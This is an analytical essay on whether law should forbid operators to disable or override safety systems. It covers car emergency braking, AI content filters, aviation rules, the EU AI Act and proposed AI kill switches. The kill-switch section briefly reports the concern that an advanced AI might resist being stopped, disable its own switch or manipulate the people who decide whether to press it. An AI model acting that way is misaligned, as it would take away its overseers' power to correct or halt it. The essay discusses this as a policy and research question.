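# Should the law forbid people to switch off AI safety systems?

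## What it means to forbid switching off a safety system

A safety system is a device or program meant to prevent or limit harm from some other activity. Examples are the automatic brakes in a car and the filters around an AI model. Most rules on artificial intelligence protect people's power over machines by requiring that a person can overrule or stop them. A less familiar kind of rule limits that power by forbidding the operator to switch off a safety system that is more reliable than the operator's own judgement. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a system in use, such as a driver, a flight crew or a company with an AI model.

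VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11619563* reproduces a complaint from one such operator, the owner of a 2025 Honda Pilot, to the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car has automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. It braked on an open road for no reason the owner could find, except perhaps a bicycle with plenty of room around it, and the owner feared that a car behind could have hit the Pilot. The owner then tried to turn the system off, but doing so takes several steps, works only while the car is stationary, and lasts only until the next start. Honda told the owner that there was no way to keep it off.

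False braking is a known problem. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records an investigation into it that covers an estimated 295,125 Hondas of other models, the Insight and the Passport. Automatic braking is a borderline case of AI. The decision to brake is fairly simple automation, but many carmakers use trained image recognition to identify cars and pedestrians.

The filters on AI models are themselves AI, trained to flag harmful text. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its cloud service Azure, calls its filters Guardrails. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter reacts. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partially or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme can apply. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on the company's help forum,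 nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict, that "we" wanted them gone completely, and that Microsoft had rejected the application. A volunteer moderator suggested trying again with more detail about the intended use. Some customers' reasons are easy to sympathise with, such as when filters block phrases clinicians need. For that case, an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site, advises the organisation to apply with examples of the phrases, a risk assessment and full audit logs.

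A lock is a design or a legal rule that keeps the operator from disabling or overriding a safety system. Honda and Microsoft have each built one. Honda's is weak because the driver can get around it one trip at a time. Microsoft's is stronger because the company can refuse a customer's request to disable the system. Both locks are product decisions, which a company can reverse with its next update. A law would take that choice away from the company as well as from the customer.

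### Law reaches machines only through people

The legal scholar Gervais (2021) argues in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* that a law cannot control an AI system directly, for example by requiring a car to brake or a model to refuse a request. Legal rules change behaviour by acting on a human mind, which can understand the rule and want to avoid the penalty. The legal system can take someone's property or freedom, but it cannot prevent a hurricane or make a crow fly west instead of east, and the same limit applies to AI systems.

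A court order telling an AI system to stop doing something has no effect until somebody responsible for the system is willing and able to obey it, by changing the code or stopping the machine. If nobody does, fining the software or sentencing it to prison achieves nothing. Gervais uses John Danaher's term "retribution gap" for the problem that autonomous systems will cause harm but are not suitable targets for the blame and punishment the law uses to influence people. Companies have no minds either, and the law treats them as persons, but humans decide what a company does, so a fine on the company still affects somebody who can react to it.

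A few statutes read as if the machine had the duties. Tennessee counts the AI system as the driver of an autonomous vehicle, and Nevada treats it as performing the physical acts that the law would otherwise require of a human driver. Neither state can punish the system, though, because AI systems are not legal persons, as Gervais points out. A court still has to find a human or a company to hold liable.

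The law therefore controls AI systems by placing duties on the people who write the code and use the product, even when those duties sound purely technical. Gervais suggests requiring users of mass-market AI systems to install updates, for instance as a condition of insuring an autonomous car, in which case the duty falls on the car's owner. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that high-risk AI systems allow human supervision while they run. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a requirement on the design of such systems, which makes it a duty for designers.

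Any "AI rule" binds humans, so we should ask which ones it binds and what it requires of them. For the Honda, a legislator could bind the carmaker, the driver, or the garage that might disconnect a sensor. For the filters, the rule could bind Microsoft, its customer, and perhaps members of the public who type prompts into the customer's product to try to get around the filters. Sometimes there is nobody suitable to bind. Gervais concedes that the responsible person may be hard to identify, or may live where the court's orders don't reach, and a ban on disabling safety systems would share that weakness with every other law.

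### Disabling, overriding and shutting down

People say "switch it off" about at least three different acts, and a law has to keep them apart.

Disabling a safety system means switching it off or weakening it while the activity it guards continues. The Honda owner wanted to drive with the automatic braking disabled, and nonplasmic wanted the model to answer with its filters disabled. Overriding a safety system means overruling one decision and leaving the system on. In many cars, a driver can override an automatic stop by pressing hard on the accelerator, and the brakes will still act the next time. Similarly, a company might let a reviewer release a single answer that a filter has blocked. A shutdown stops the whole activity, including the machine that causes the danger, as when the driver parks the car or the company takes the model offline.

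The difference matters because shutting down a dangerous machine usually removes the danger, while disabling its safety system does not. Once the car is parked, there is no collision for the brakes to prevent. If the driver instead switches off the automatic braking and carries on at motorway speed, every collision that was possible before is still possible, and only the driver's own reactions can prevent it. Similarly, the AI model can't produce anything harmful while it is offline, but with its filters removed it can produce whatever they used to catch.

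A ban on disabling safety systems therefore need not limit anyone's power to shut a machine down. Even under the strictest ban, the Honda owner could still stop the car at any moment and leave it in the garage for good. A ban could also help protect the power to shut a machine down. *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* proposes a mandatory kill switch, which interrupts an AI system's processes temporarily or permanently. The ban would cover this switch because it is itself a safety system.

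Anyone drafting a ban has to decide how much weakening, or how many overrides, amount to switching a safety system off. Microsoft lets all its customers change the severity thresholds on its filters but wants to approve anything it regards as turning the filters off, even though a loose enough threshold has much the same effect. Similarly, a driver who cancels every automatic stop has in effect disabled automatic braking, although each override leaves the system on.

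Some machines are dangerous to stop. If the crew of an aircraft shut down the engines at cruising height, the aircraft is still high and moving fast, and somebody still has to fly it to the ground. The crew of such a machine have to bring it to a safe state before they shut it down, and its safety systems have to keep working until then.

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid, an engineer who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes three cases. People can override a system if they have the time, knowledge and skill to judge what it is doing. If they lack these but stopping is harmless, an automatic off switch can stop the system instead. Computerised stock markets, for example, suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a set range, which takes only simple automation, not AI. Other systems must keep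 running until they reach what McDermid calls a minimum risk state. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and reach the side of the road, and a ship may need several days to get to port, unless it can hold its position and wait for a rescue mission. Until then, the system has to operate safely even if parts of it have failed. McDermid considers this the hardest case in which to establish justified confidence beforehand.

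Shutting down a machine can be hard to distinguish from disabling its safety system until the machine reaches a safe state. Someone who cuts the power to self-driving software on a motorway has formally shut the machine down, but the car is still moving with nothing steering it. In effect, that person has removed a safeguard while the danger remains. A law that guarantees people the power to shut down such a machine must therefore specify whether shutdown means that the software has stopped or that the car is standing safely at the roadside.

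The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act raised a similar problem. Article 14 was to give human overseers the power to disregard, override or reverse a system's decisions and to interrupt its operation. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the Parliament's version added that people should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". This wording covers much more than the ship at sea. Read literally, it means that a human overseer should stay out whenever the system does better alone.

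### Three forms of the rule

Laws against switching off safety systems already exist, mostly for machines much simpler than today's AI, and they come in three forms.

**The maker may not supply an off switch.** The US federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) forbids carmakers to provide a control that puts automatic braking into a mode that doesn't meet the standard's performance requirements. The ban applies to cars built from September 2029, or from September 2031 if the proposal in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is adopted.

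**The user may not tamper.** eCFR's *Passenger information requirements and smoking prohibitions* forbids anyone on US commuter and charter flights to "tamper with, disable, or destroy" a smoke detector in the lavatory. This example involves no AI and hardly any automation.

**The user must follow the system's instruction.** When an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, they must do so at once, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. This is the British version of the rule, published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. The system is conventional automation that uses signals from nearby aircraft.

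The first two forms concern disabling. The duty to follow an instruction concerns override, and it is much more demanding because it governs what pilots do at the moment when they may believe the system is wrong. It also binds controllers. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The same British rule requires crews to keep the system switched on during flight, with a few exceptions, so one rule can combine two of the forms.

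Each form of the ban leaves someone uncovered. If the law only forbids carmakers to fit an off switch, an owner who pulls a fuse has not broken it. If it only forbids users to tamper, manufacturers can still sell machines with a convenient off button. Legislators can close part of the gap by also binding the businesses between manufacturer and user. US law has a general ban on making vehicle safety equipment inoperative. CustomsMobile's *Automatic emergency braking*, a copy of the regulation that exempts businesses from this ban when they modify police cars, shows that it covers dealers and repair businesses as well as manufacturers.

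Microsoft's arrangement is similar to the first form, but private. The company controls who can switch off the safety system and allows only customers it has vetted to do so, under a contract.

### Four positions

People take four positions on such rules. Some think the law should stop operators from disabling or overriding a safety system that is more reliable than their own judgement, so the Honda owner would have to accept the brakes. Others think a person should always be able to overrule the system, however good its record. A third group thinks whoever owns the car or runs the model should decide which safeguards it has. The fourth position is that the law should generally forbid switching safety systems off, but specify who may do so and under what conditions.

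## The case for forbidding it

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should sometimes require the use of AI and sometimes keep people from interfering with it. In her view, AI already does well in high-stakes fields such as medicine and transport, yet the higher the stakes, the more legislators want a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, the system's decisions. Lobel finds hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders that would restrict AI, but virtually none that would require it where it has proved safer than people. Laws do already require some simpler automation, such as automatic braking and collision avoidance.

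Lobel blames a double standard in public debate, which focuses on the machine's failures and overlooks how often people fail at the same task. She attributes this to familiar biases: people prefer whatever is already in place, feel losses more than gains, distrust what seems artificial and overrate their own performance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted, in an interview she quotes, that being a lot safer than people would not be enough for self-driving cars. A survey by City, University of London, described in North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?*, fits that prediction. Of the respondents, 61% wanted driverless cars to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision at all, and only 18% were comfortable with cars as safe as the average driver. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a careful driver who switches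 to a machine with an average driver's record takes on more risk.

Lobel would compare machine and human on six axes: performance (accuracy, consistency, safety and speed), how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and who is liable when it does harm. The comparison can favour the machine where people assume the opposite. For example, a driver who brakes too late often can't explain why, while an automated car may have kept a log, even though critics call AI a black box. A shorter version, Lobel's *The Case for Automation Rights*, lists seven factors. The main addition is the protection of rights and liberties, including equality and privacy.

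Where the machine does better in this comparison, Lobel wants a right to demand AI and a duty to deploy it. She goes further, arguing that the law must, under certain circumstances, "prohibit human intervention as a matter of fairness, welfare, and justice". She does not define those circumstances or give a figure for how much better the machine must be, though she thinks "a lot safer" should be enough.

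Her comparison suits a ban on disabling a safety system, because an operator who disables it falls back on human judgement alone. It is less suited to a ban on overriding the system, because there we need to compare the machine alone with the machine plus a person who can overrule it. The two together can do better than the machine alone, even when the machine does better than the person alone.

Lobel's road traffic statistics have a related weakness. She cites NHTSA for the claim that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* gives 93%, from a 2008 NHTSA survey, but only 67% for accidents with injuries in Germany in 2015, where the statistics agency counted driver misconduct. None of these figures measures how many crashes a machine would have prevented. Machines make mistakes too, and crash statistics leave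 out dangerous situations that drivers escaped safely.

### What the aviation rule requires

Lobel's best example of a rule that keeps humans from the controls comes from aviation. Airliners at cruising height may fly as little as 1,000 feet above or below one another only if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She presents this as part of the industry's practice of having pilots give up the controls in harsh weather and the riskiest conditions, because there is little room for error.

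Aircraft routinely fly with close vertical spacing between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, in good weather and bad. According to CustomsMobile's *Appendix G to Part 91*, a copy of the US regulation, an aircraft in this airspace needs two independent systems for measuring altitude, an alert for deviations, and an automatic system that can hold the altitude to within 65 feet in calm air (130 feet for some older types). The regulation itself does not require the crew to keep the automatic system on. Under *AC 91-85B* (2019), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the system must be engaged during level cruise unless circumstances such as turbulence, or the need to readjust the aircraft's balance, require the crew to disengage it.

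So rough air is a reason to switch the autopilot off, nearly the opposite of Lobel's reading. The pilots themselves also check that the two main altimeters agree to within 200 feet, and about once an hour they compare them with a standby instrument. If the automatic system fails, the crew report it to air traffic control. The controller then keeps the aircraft 2,000 feet above or below others, or far enough away horizontally, and normally clears it to leave the airspace.

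Holding an altitude is ordinary automation and involves no AI. The example is still useful to Lobel because it shows that pilots and passengers already live every day with a duty to leave a machine on, with exceptions. But the duty is a condition of using particular airspace. An operator who can't or won't meet it can still fly lower, whereas a general ban on disabling a car's brakes would apply on every road.

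### The truck bills

Lobel's other main example is California's Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human driver aboard self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds. The state legislature passed the bill in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lobel approves of the veto, and reports that Newsom pointed to evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety and that a trucker's override could make the roads less safe.

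The veto letter contains neither point. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called the bill unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could already regulate these trucks and suspend permits. A year later the legislature passed a nearly identical bill, and Newsom vetoed that too. The Office of the Governor's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) notes that 35 jurisdictions had already authorised testing of such trucks. Both vetoes rejected a duty to have a human on board, but neither stopped a company from putting one there or that person from taking the wheel.

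The California DMV prohibited driverless heavy trucks until April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. It must also give first responders access to a manual override. Even a regulator willing to remove the driver wants someone at the scene of an accident to be able to take control.

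The unions oppose all this on grounds of both safety and jobs. After the 2023 veto, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, the head of the California Labor Federation, called driverless trucks dangerous and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). In August 2026 the truckers' union sued over the new rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Lobel asks legislators to keep safety and jobs separate. She is right in the narrow sense that job losses are no evidence about whether drivers or software crash more often, but a legislator voting on a bill still has to weigh both.

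Her observation that lawmakers side with the human still holds, at least in California, where Newsom signed rules in autumn 2026 that limit how AI can override workers, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

### A car that ignores its passenger

Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, and the technology writer Melba Kurman reach a similar conclusion from how people behave behind the wheel. In "Your Robot Car Should Ignore You", a Nautilus essay from their book *Driverless: Intelligent Cars and the Road Ahead* (MIT Press, 2016), they argue that humans and software should not take turns driving. Driving is tedious, so people gladly hand it over and stop paying attention, but then have to take over in an emergency.

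They compare this to dividing a critical task between two people, a management mistake that one of them learned about in naval officer training. Each person may assume that the other will act. Drivers also lose skill, so somebody who hasn't driven for months will drive badly when they suddenly have to take over from the car.

Google saw the inattention in 2012, when it let employees use self-driving cars on the motorway part of their commute. It warned them to watch the road all the time and filmed them. One turned right round to look for a phone charger on the back seat. In 2015 Google announced that it would work only on cars that need no human help. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* quotes a later safety report in which Google's successor company Waymo attributed the decision to test drivers trusting the system too much and not watching the road closely enough to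 take over safely.

Lipson and Kurman also describe an experiment at Virginia Tech, in which researchers put 12 people on a test track in cars that kept to their lane and controlled their own speed and braking. With the lane-keeping on, seven of the drivers watched a DVD at some point and three read. Over about three hours, the drivers looked away from the road roughly a third of the time. But the researchers had set out to tempt them. They supplied food and reading material, asked the drivers to imagine a long trip, and seated a colleague next to them who was watching a film. The results therefore show only how a very small group behaved when encouraged to relax.

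The deadliest case in the essay is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew made errors that crashed the aircraft into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Because the autopilot disconnected on its own, the accident is evidence about the danger of suddenly handing control to pilots, but little evidence about the danger of letting them override a working system.

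The whole argument has the same limit. It supports building cars that never need their passengers to take over, but it doesn't explain why a passenger who is awake and sees a child in the road should be unable to stop the car. It also has little bearing on the Honda's automatic braking, which intervenes only for a moment while a person drives.

Google's 2014 prototype had no steering wheel or brake pedal, so its passengers could not drive it, and Lipson and Kurman can imagine a law that one day requires full autonomy for safety. The legal scholars Seidman and Gaon (2020) go further in *A Future without Human Driving*. They favour phasing in a ban on human driving, at least once driverless cars are a practical alternative. They acknowledge that people would lose the sense of power many get from driving, as well as one of the few places where people of every background have to deal with each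 other.

### Bad judgement under stress

The literature mixes several arguments that support different laws. One is that people make their worst decisions when the stakes are highest, because an operator in an emergency is frightened, has only seconds to act and lacks some of the facts. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* adds alcohol, fatigue, rage and loss of consciousness to these problems, and concludes that too much of the responsibility for road safety rests on the driver. On this argument, a rule that people wrote calmly, using data, should override a decision that one person makes in a panic.

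Forbidding people to switch off a safety system works only if the system handles the emergency better than the person does. But the emergency may begin with the failure of equipment the system depends on. On Air France Flight 447, the crew lost both the autopilot and their speed readings when sensors failed.

Stress also justifies less than a full ban, because it is a reason only to stop people overriding a system while they are under stress. An owner who reads the manual at home and decides to do without automatic braking is not under stress. Honda's design already deals with panicking drivers, because automatic braking can be turned off only while the car is stationary. Drink and fatigue are harder to deal with, since a drunk driver can turn it off in the driveway and then set off.

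### Temptation

An operator may also know that the safety system is right and switch it off anyway to save time or money. Lipson and Kurman mention that University of Pennsylvania researchers interviewed 30 teenagers about phones and driving. The teenagers texted at the wheel even though they understood the danger, so more information would hardly have helped them. Some waited for a red light to text, and some decided that checking Twitter didn't count as texting.

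Businesses face stronger temptations to switch safety systems off. Suppose a haulage company's systems make its trucks brake early and keep long distances, while a competitor has switched these functions off and delivers sooner. The careful company loses customers until it does the same. Its drivers may object, but they are in a weak position to refuse a manager who wants the load delivered by six. A ban would bind both companies, so neither would gain by breaking it unless it could avoid detection. It would also give drivers legal grounds to refuse.

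This is the most direct argument for a ban on disabling safety systems. Requiring the haulage company to buy the system would not be enough, because the company already has it and somebody turns it off.

But people also switch systems off because the systems are bad. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* warns that a self-driving car built for absolute safety would have to drive so cautiously that many drivers might switch it off, or others might overtake it dangerously. The manufacturer could learn from how many drivers switch it off, and a ban would remove that information. A company that sells a safety system also gains financially when the law forbids customers to turn it off, so the evidence that the system beats human judgement should come from somebody else.

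### Risk to other people

Adults may take many risks with their own lives. They have a much weaker claim to take risks with other people's. The North Dakota article builds a moral duty to use self-driving cars on this difference, and sets five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The technology significantly lowers the risks that a person imposes on others without their consent.
- The harm at stake is severe.
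- No considerably better alternative achieves the same ends more efficiently.
- No alternative spreads the risks significantly more fairly.
- The technology does not burden its user excessively.

The article calls such a duty an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and describes the duty as moral, not legal. The case is strongest, according to the article, for unusually dangerous drivers, such as those who are drunk or have certain medical conditions.

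The reasoning also applies to a ban on disabling safety systems, and in one respect it is stronger there. Leaving automatic braking on costs the owner nothing extra, while a duty to use a self-driving car can mean buying a new one. The owner does have to accept the irritation and danger of false activations, when the car brakes without cause. But the pedestrian in front of the car never agreed to the owner's decision to turn the braking off.

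The safety system's mistakes can also harm other people. The Honda owner worried about the driver behind, who hadn't consented to the risk of a sudden stop, just as the pedestrian hadn't consented to the risk of a car that didn't stop. A legislator who argues for a ban to protect third parties has to consider all of them. If the brakes slam on for no reason with a truck close behind, everybody is safer when the driver can override them, so concern for third parties can justify both a ban on disabling the system and a right to override it.

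The argument does not apply where nobody else is at risk, such as when a person switches off the driver aids in a single-seat car on an empty private track.

### Coordination

Some machines are useful only if nearly everybody leaves them on. Air traffic controllers, for example, can stack aircraft 1,000 feet apart because they can rely on each one to hold its height. An aircraft without a working autopilot takes up twice the vertical space. If many crews chose to fly by hand, controllers would have to go back to wider spacing for everyone, including the crews who had kept their autopilots on.

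Collision avoidance depends even more on pilots following instructions. When two aircraft converge, their systems coordinate so that one is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who descends when told to climb flies towards the other aircraft. For machines that coordinate in this way, the argument supports a ban on overriding them as well as on disabling them, because a pilot who overrides one instruction also undermines the instruction given to the other pilot.

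The argument is weaker on the road, at least for now. Lipson and Kurman report that human drivers caused Google's first 17 minor collisions, often because the self-driving car's strict obedience to traffic law surprised them. Their short-term remedy was to make the cars drive more like people, "carelessly and illegally". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* objects that cars would then break the law systematically, and that designers would be deciding which traffic rules count, even though those rules have the backing of an elected legislature. Removing the human drivers, as Seidman and Gaon eventually want to do, is one solution, but it goes far beyond forbidding people to disable a safety system. While most cars still have human drivers, one more person taking the wheel hardly changes anything, though the loss each such person causes grows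 as automation spreads.

Automatic braking barely involves coordination. It protects the pedestrian in front of one car whether or not the neighbours have theirs switched on.

### How good does the machine have to be?

None of these arguments establishes how reliable a system must be before a ban on overriding it does more good than harm. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the answer depends on.

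Consider only the cases in which operators would override the system if they could. Let q be the share of these overrides that are justified, meaning that they would lead to a better outcome than obeying the system. Let A be the average loss from an unjustified override, and B the average loss when a ban prevents a justified one.

Without a ban, the operator overrides every time and is mistaken in a share 1 − q of the cases, so the expected loss is (1 − q) × A. With a ban, the system prevails every time and is mistaken in a share q of the cases, so the expected loss is q × B. The ban does better when q × B is smaller than (1 − q) × A, which is the same as

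q < A / (A + B)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and a ban helps when fewer than half of the overrides are justified.

Now let A be 10 and B be 1, as might be true of a system whose correct warnings prevent crashes and whose false ones only waste some time. The threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The ban then reduces losses even if nine out of ten overrides are justified, because the tenth does more harm than the other nine prevent.

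Values of 10 for A and 100 for B represent a system that does terrible damage when it is wrong and nobody can stop it. The threshold falls to 10/110, or about 0.09, so the ban does more good than harm only if fewer than one override in eleven is justified.

Equally skilled operators can need opposite rules, depending on how much harm it does to block a justified override. If 30% of their overrides are justified and each unjustified one does 10 units of harm, allowing overrides causes an average of 7 units of harm per case. A ban causes an average of 0.3 units if blocking a justified override does 1 unit of harm, and 30 units if it does 100.

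The formula does not include the system's overall reliability. Suppose that a system gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, while its operator, working alone, would get 950 right. The operator overrides the system 12 times, and 8 of these overrides are justified. Together they get 994 right, since the operator corrects 8 errors and adds 4. If the operator disables the system, the result drops to 950. If all errors are equally harmful, the best law for this case forbids disabling the system and permits overriding it. But if the operator overrides it 40 times, again with 8 justified, they get only 966 right together. That is worse than the system alone, so a ban on overriding makes sense too. Whether to ban overriding therefore depends on how often people's overrides are justified, which researchers have to measure for each kind of system.

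Rare disasters can dominate B, and a few years of records may contain none of them. The formula also assumes that everyone obeys the ban, although some owners will pull the fuse, and that nothing else changes. Operators who can't intervene may stop watching, and manufacturers may be slower to fix false activations if customers can't switch the product off. Finally, the formula compares a ban only with complete freedom to override. A legislator could also require a short delay or a second person's approval before an override, or let people stop the whole machine.

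The argument for a ban also depends on adding up different people's losses as if they were interchangeable. By that measure, a ban that saves ten pedestrians but kills one driver, who saw the danger and had no way to act, is a large net gain. Some people would reject the ban because of that driver's death.

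## The case for leaving the last word to a person

Most current AI law is meant to ensure that anyone who sees a danger coming can act. The European Union has written this aim into two laws, and some British legislators want ministers to be able to shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include AI that sorts job applicants, rates borrowers, or serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The developer must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

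- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

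When face recognition or another system identifies someone at a distance, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that installed a stop button but forbade the people overseeing the system to press it would probably not comply.

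The final Act does not contain the European Parliament's 2023 wording, under which people should not interfere where that makes matters worse.

Reversing an output is an override, and pressing the stop button is a shutdown. Neither lets anyone disable a safety system and keep operating without it, but the right "not to use" a high-risk system can, when that system is itself a safeguard. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. If the staff of a waterworks decide not to use it while the water keeps flowing, they have disabled a safety system. A national law forbidding this would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, unless the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow such a ban.

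Article 14 does not apply directly to the Honda's brakes or to an autopilot. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and a year later to AI built into products such as lifts and toys. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

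Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a related right since May 2018. They don't have to accept a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A typical case is a website that refuses a loan without any employee looking at the application. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

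A company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer suggests. In a December 2023 case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 gives powers to whoever supervises the machine, while Article 22 gives a right to the person the decision affects. Article 22 also leaves more room for a lock, because a legislature may authorise fully automated decisions if it adds suitable safeguards.

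### Kill switches required by law

In *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, Gervais recommends, as a simple precaution, that the law require a kill switch in every AI system, not just high-risk ones. A machine built to reach an objective may do so by harmful means, and programmers cannot list all of those in advance. A switch lets people stop a harm that nobody foresaw and correct the code while the machine is off.

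Gervais considers such switches necessary but far from sufficient. A machine that is off can't complete its task, so an advanced system might resist being stopped. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that it might find its own switch and disable it. It might also learn to manipulate the people who decide whether to press the switch. Copies of the software can also exist in many places, so stopping one may achieve little. To address the problem of resistance, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to interrupt an AI agent repeatedly without teaching it to prevent the interruptions or bring them about.

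A rule requiring a kill switch for "any AI system" would also cover the filter around an AI model. A switch for the filter alone would let someone turn off a safety system while the model kept running. A careful drafter would require a switch that stops the model, or the model and the filter together.

The most detailed recent proposal is British. In *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed "last-resort powers" for the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister. Eleven other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents, sponsored the amendment. The campaign group ControlAI describes its work with Sobel on the amendment in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

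The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or only of AI systems that it makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised important network and information systems, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

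Sobel's clause would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, practise using it regularly, and investigate what went wrong before starting up again. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. An operator who removed the shutdown equipment would therefore commit an offence, so this proposal to give a person the last word includes a ban on disabling a safety system.

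The clause covers only AI that is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so on a literal reading its powers would not apply to a model that escaped from a company's internal tests. Shutting down a whole data centre would also stop everything else running there, possibly including safety systems that protect other activities.

The House of Commons did not add the amendment to the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments MPs voted on during the final debate on 16 June, and Sobel's is not among them. The Commons then passed the bill. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September.

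The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report explaining the government's view that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

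This is a good reason not to rely on the switch, but a weaker reason not to have one. A British order could stop an attack from servers in London, though not one from servers in Virginia. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. The committee also noted that most leading developers are American or Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction.

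### Conditions the system was not built for

The first reason to keep a person in charge is that a safety system's record is a poor guide to how it will perform outside the conditions in which people have tested and used it. Software trained on camera images of ordinary traffic may have to deal with a load of mattresses on the motorway, or a sensor may fail and feed the software false readings, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX. The system then acts on wrong information about its surroundings, and a person who looks out of the window may be the only one to notice.

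High average accuracy can hide this weakness. A hypothetical system might make a million decisions, 1,000 of them in unusual conditions, and get one in 1,000 ordinary cases wrong and half of the unusual ones. That makes 999 ordinary errors and 500 unusual ones, so the system is right about 99.85% of the time. If an operator overrides it only in the unusual cases and gets 80% of those right, the unusual errors fall from 500 to 200, and the total falls from 1,499 to 1,199.

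This operator, however, recognises every unusual case. Suppose the operator also mistakes 1% of the ordinary cases for unusual ones, and is right in 95% of those. That adds 9,990 overrides, in which the operator makes about 500 errors and the system would have made about 10. The total number of errors rises to roughly 1,690, which is worse than with no operator. Operators therefore have to be good at recognising unusual cases as well as handling them. Ordinary cases are so much more common that even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

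In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Tschider (2024) doubts that most people can intervene knowledgeably in modern AI, because they usually know neither the range of decisions a system can make nor the ways it can malfunction. In Tschider's view, developers have made people the safety feature of otherwise unsafe products instead of making the products safe. Studies have found that human oversight often fails, which lends some support to Tschider's doubt about people's ability to intervene.

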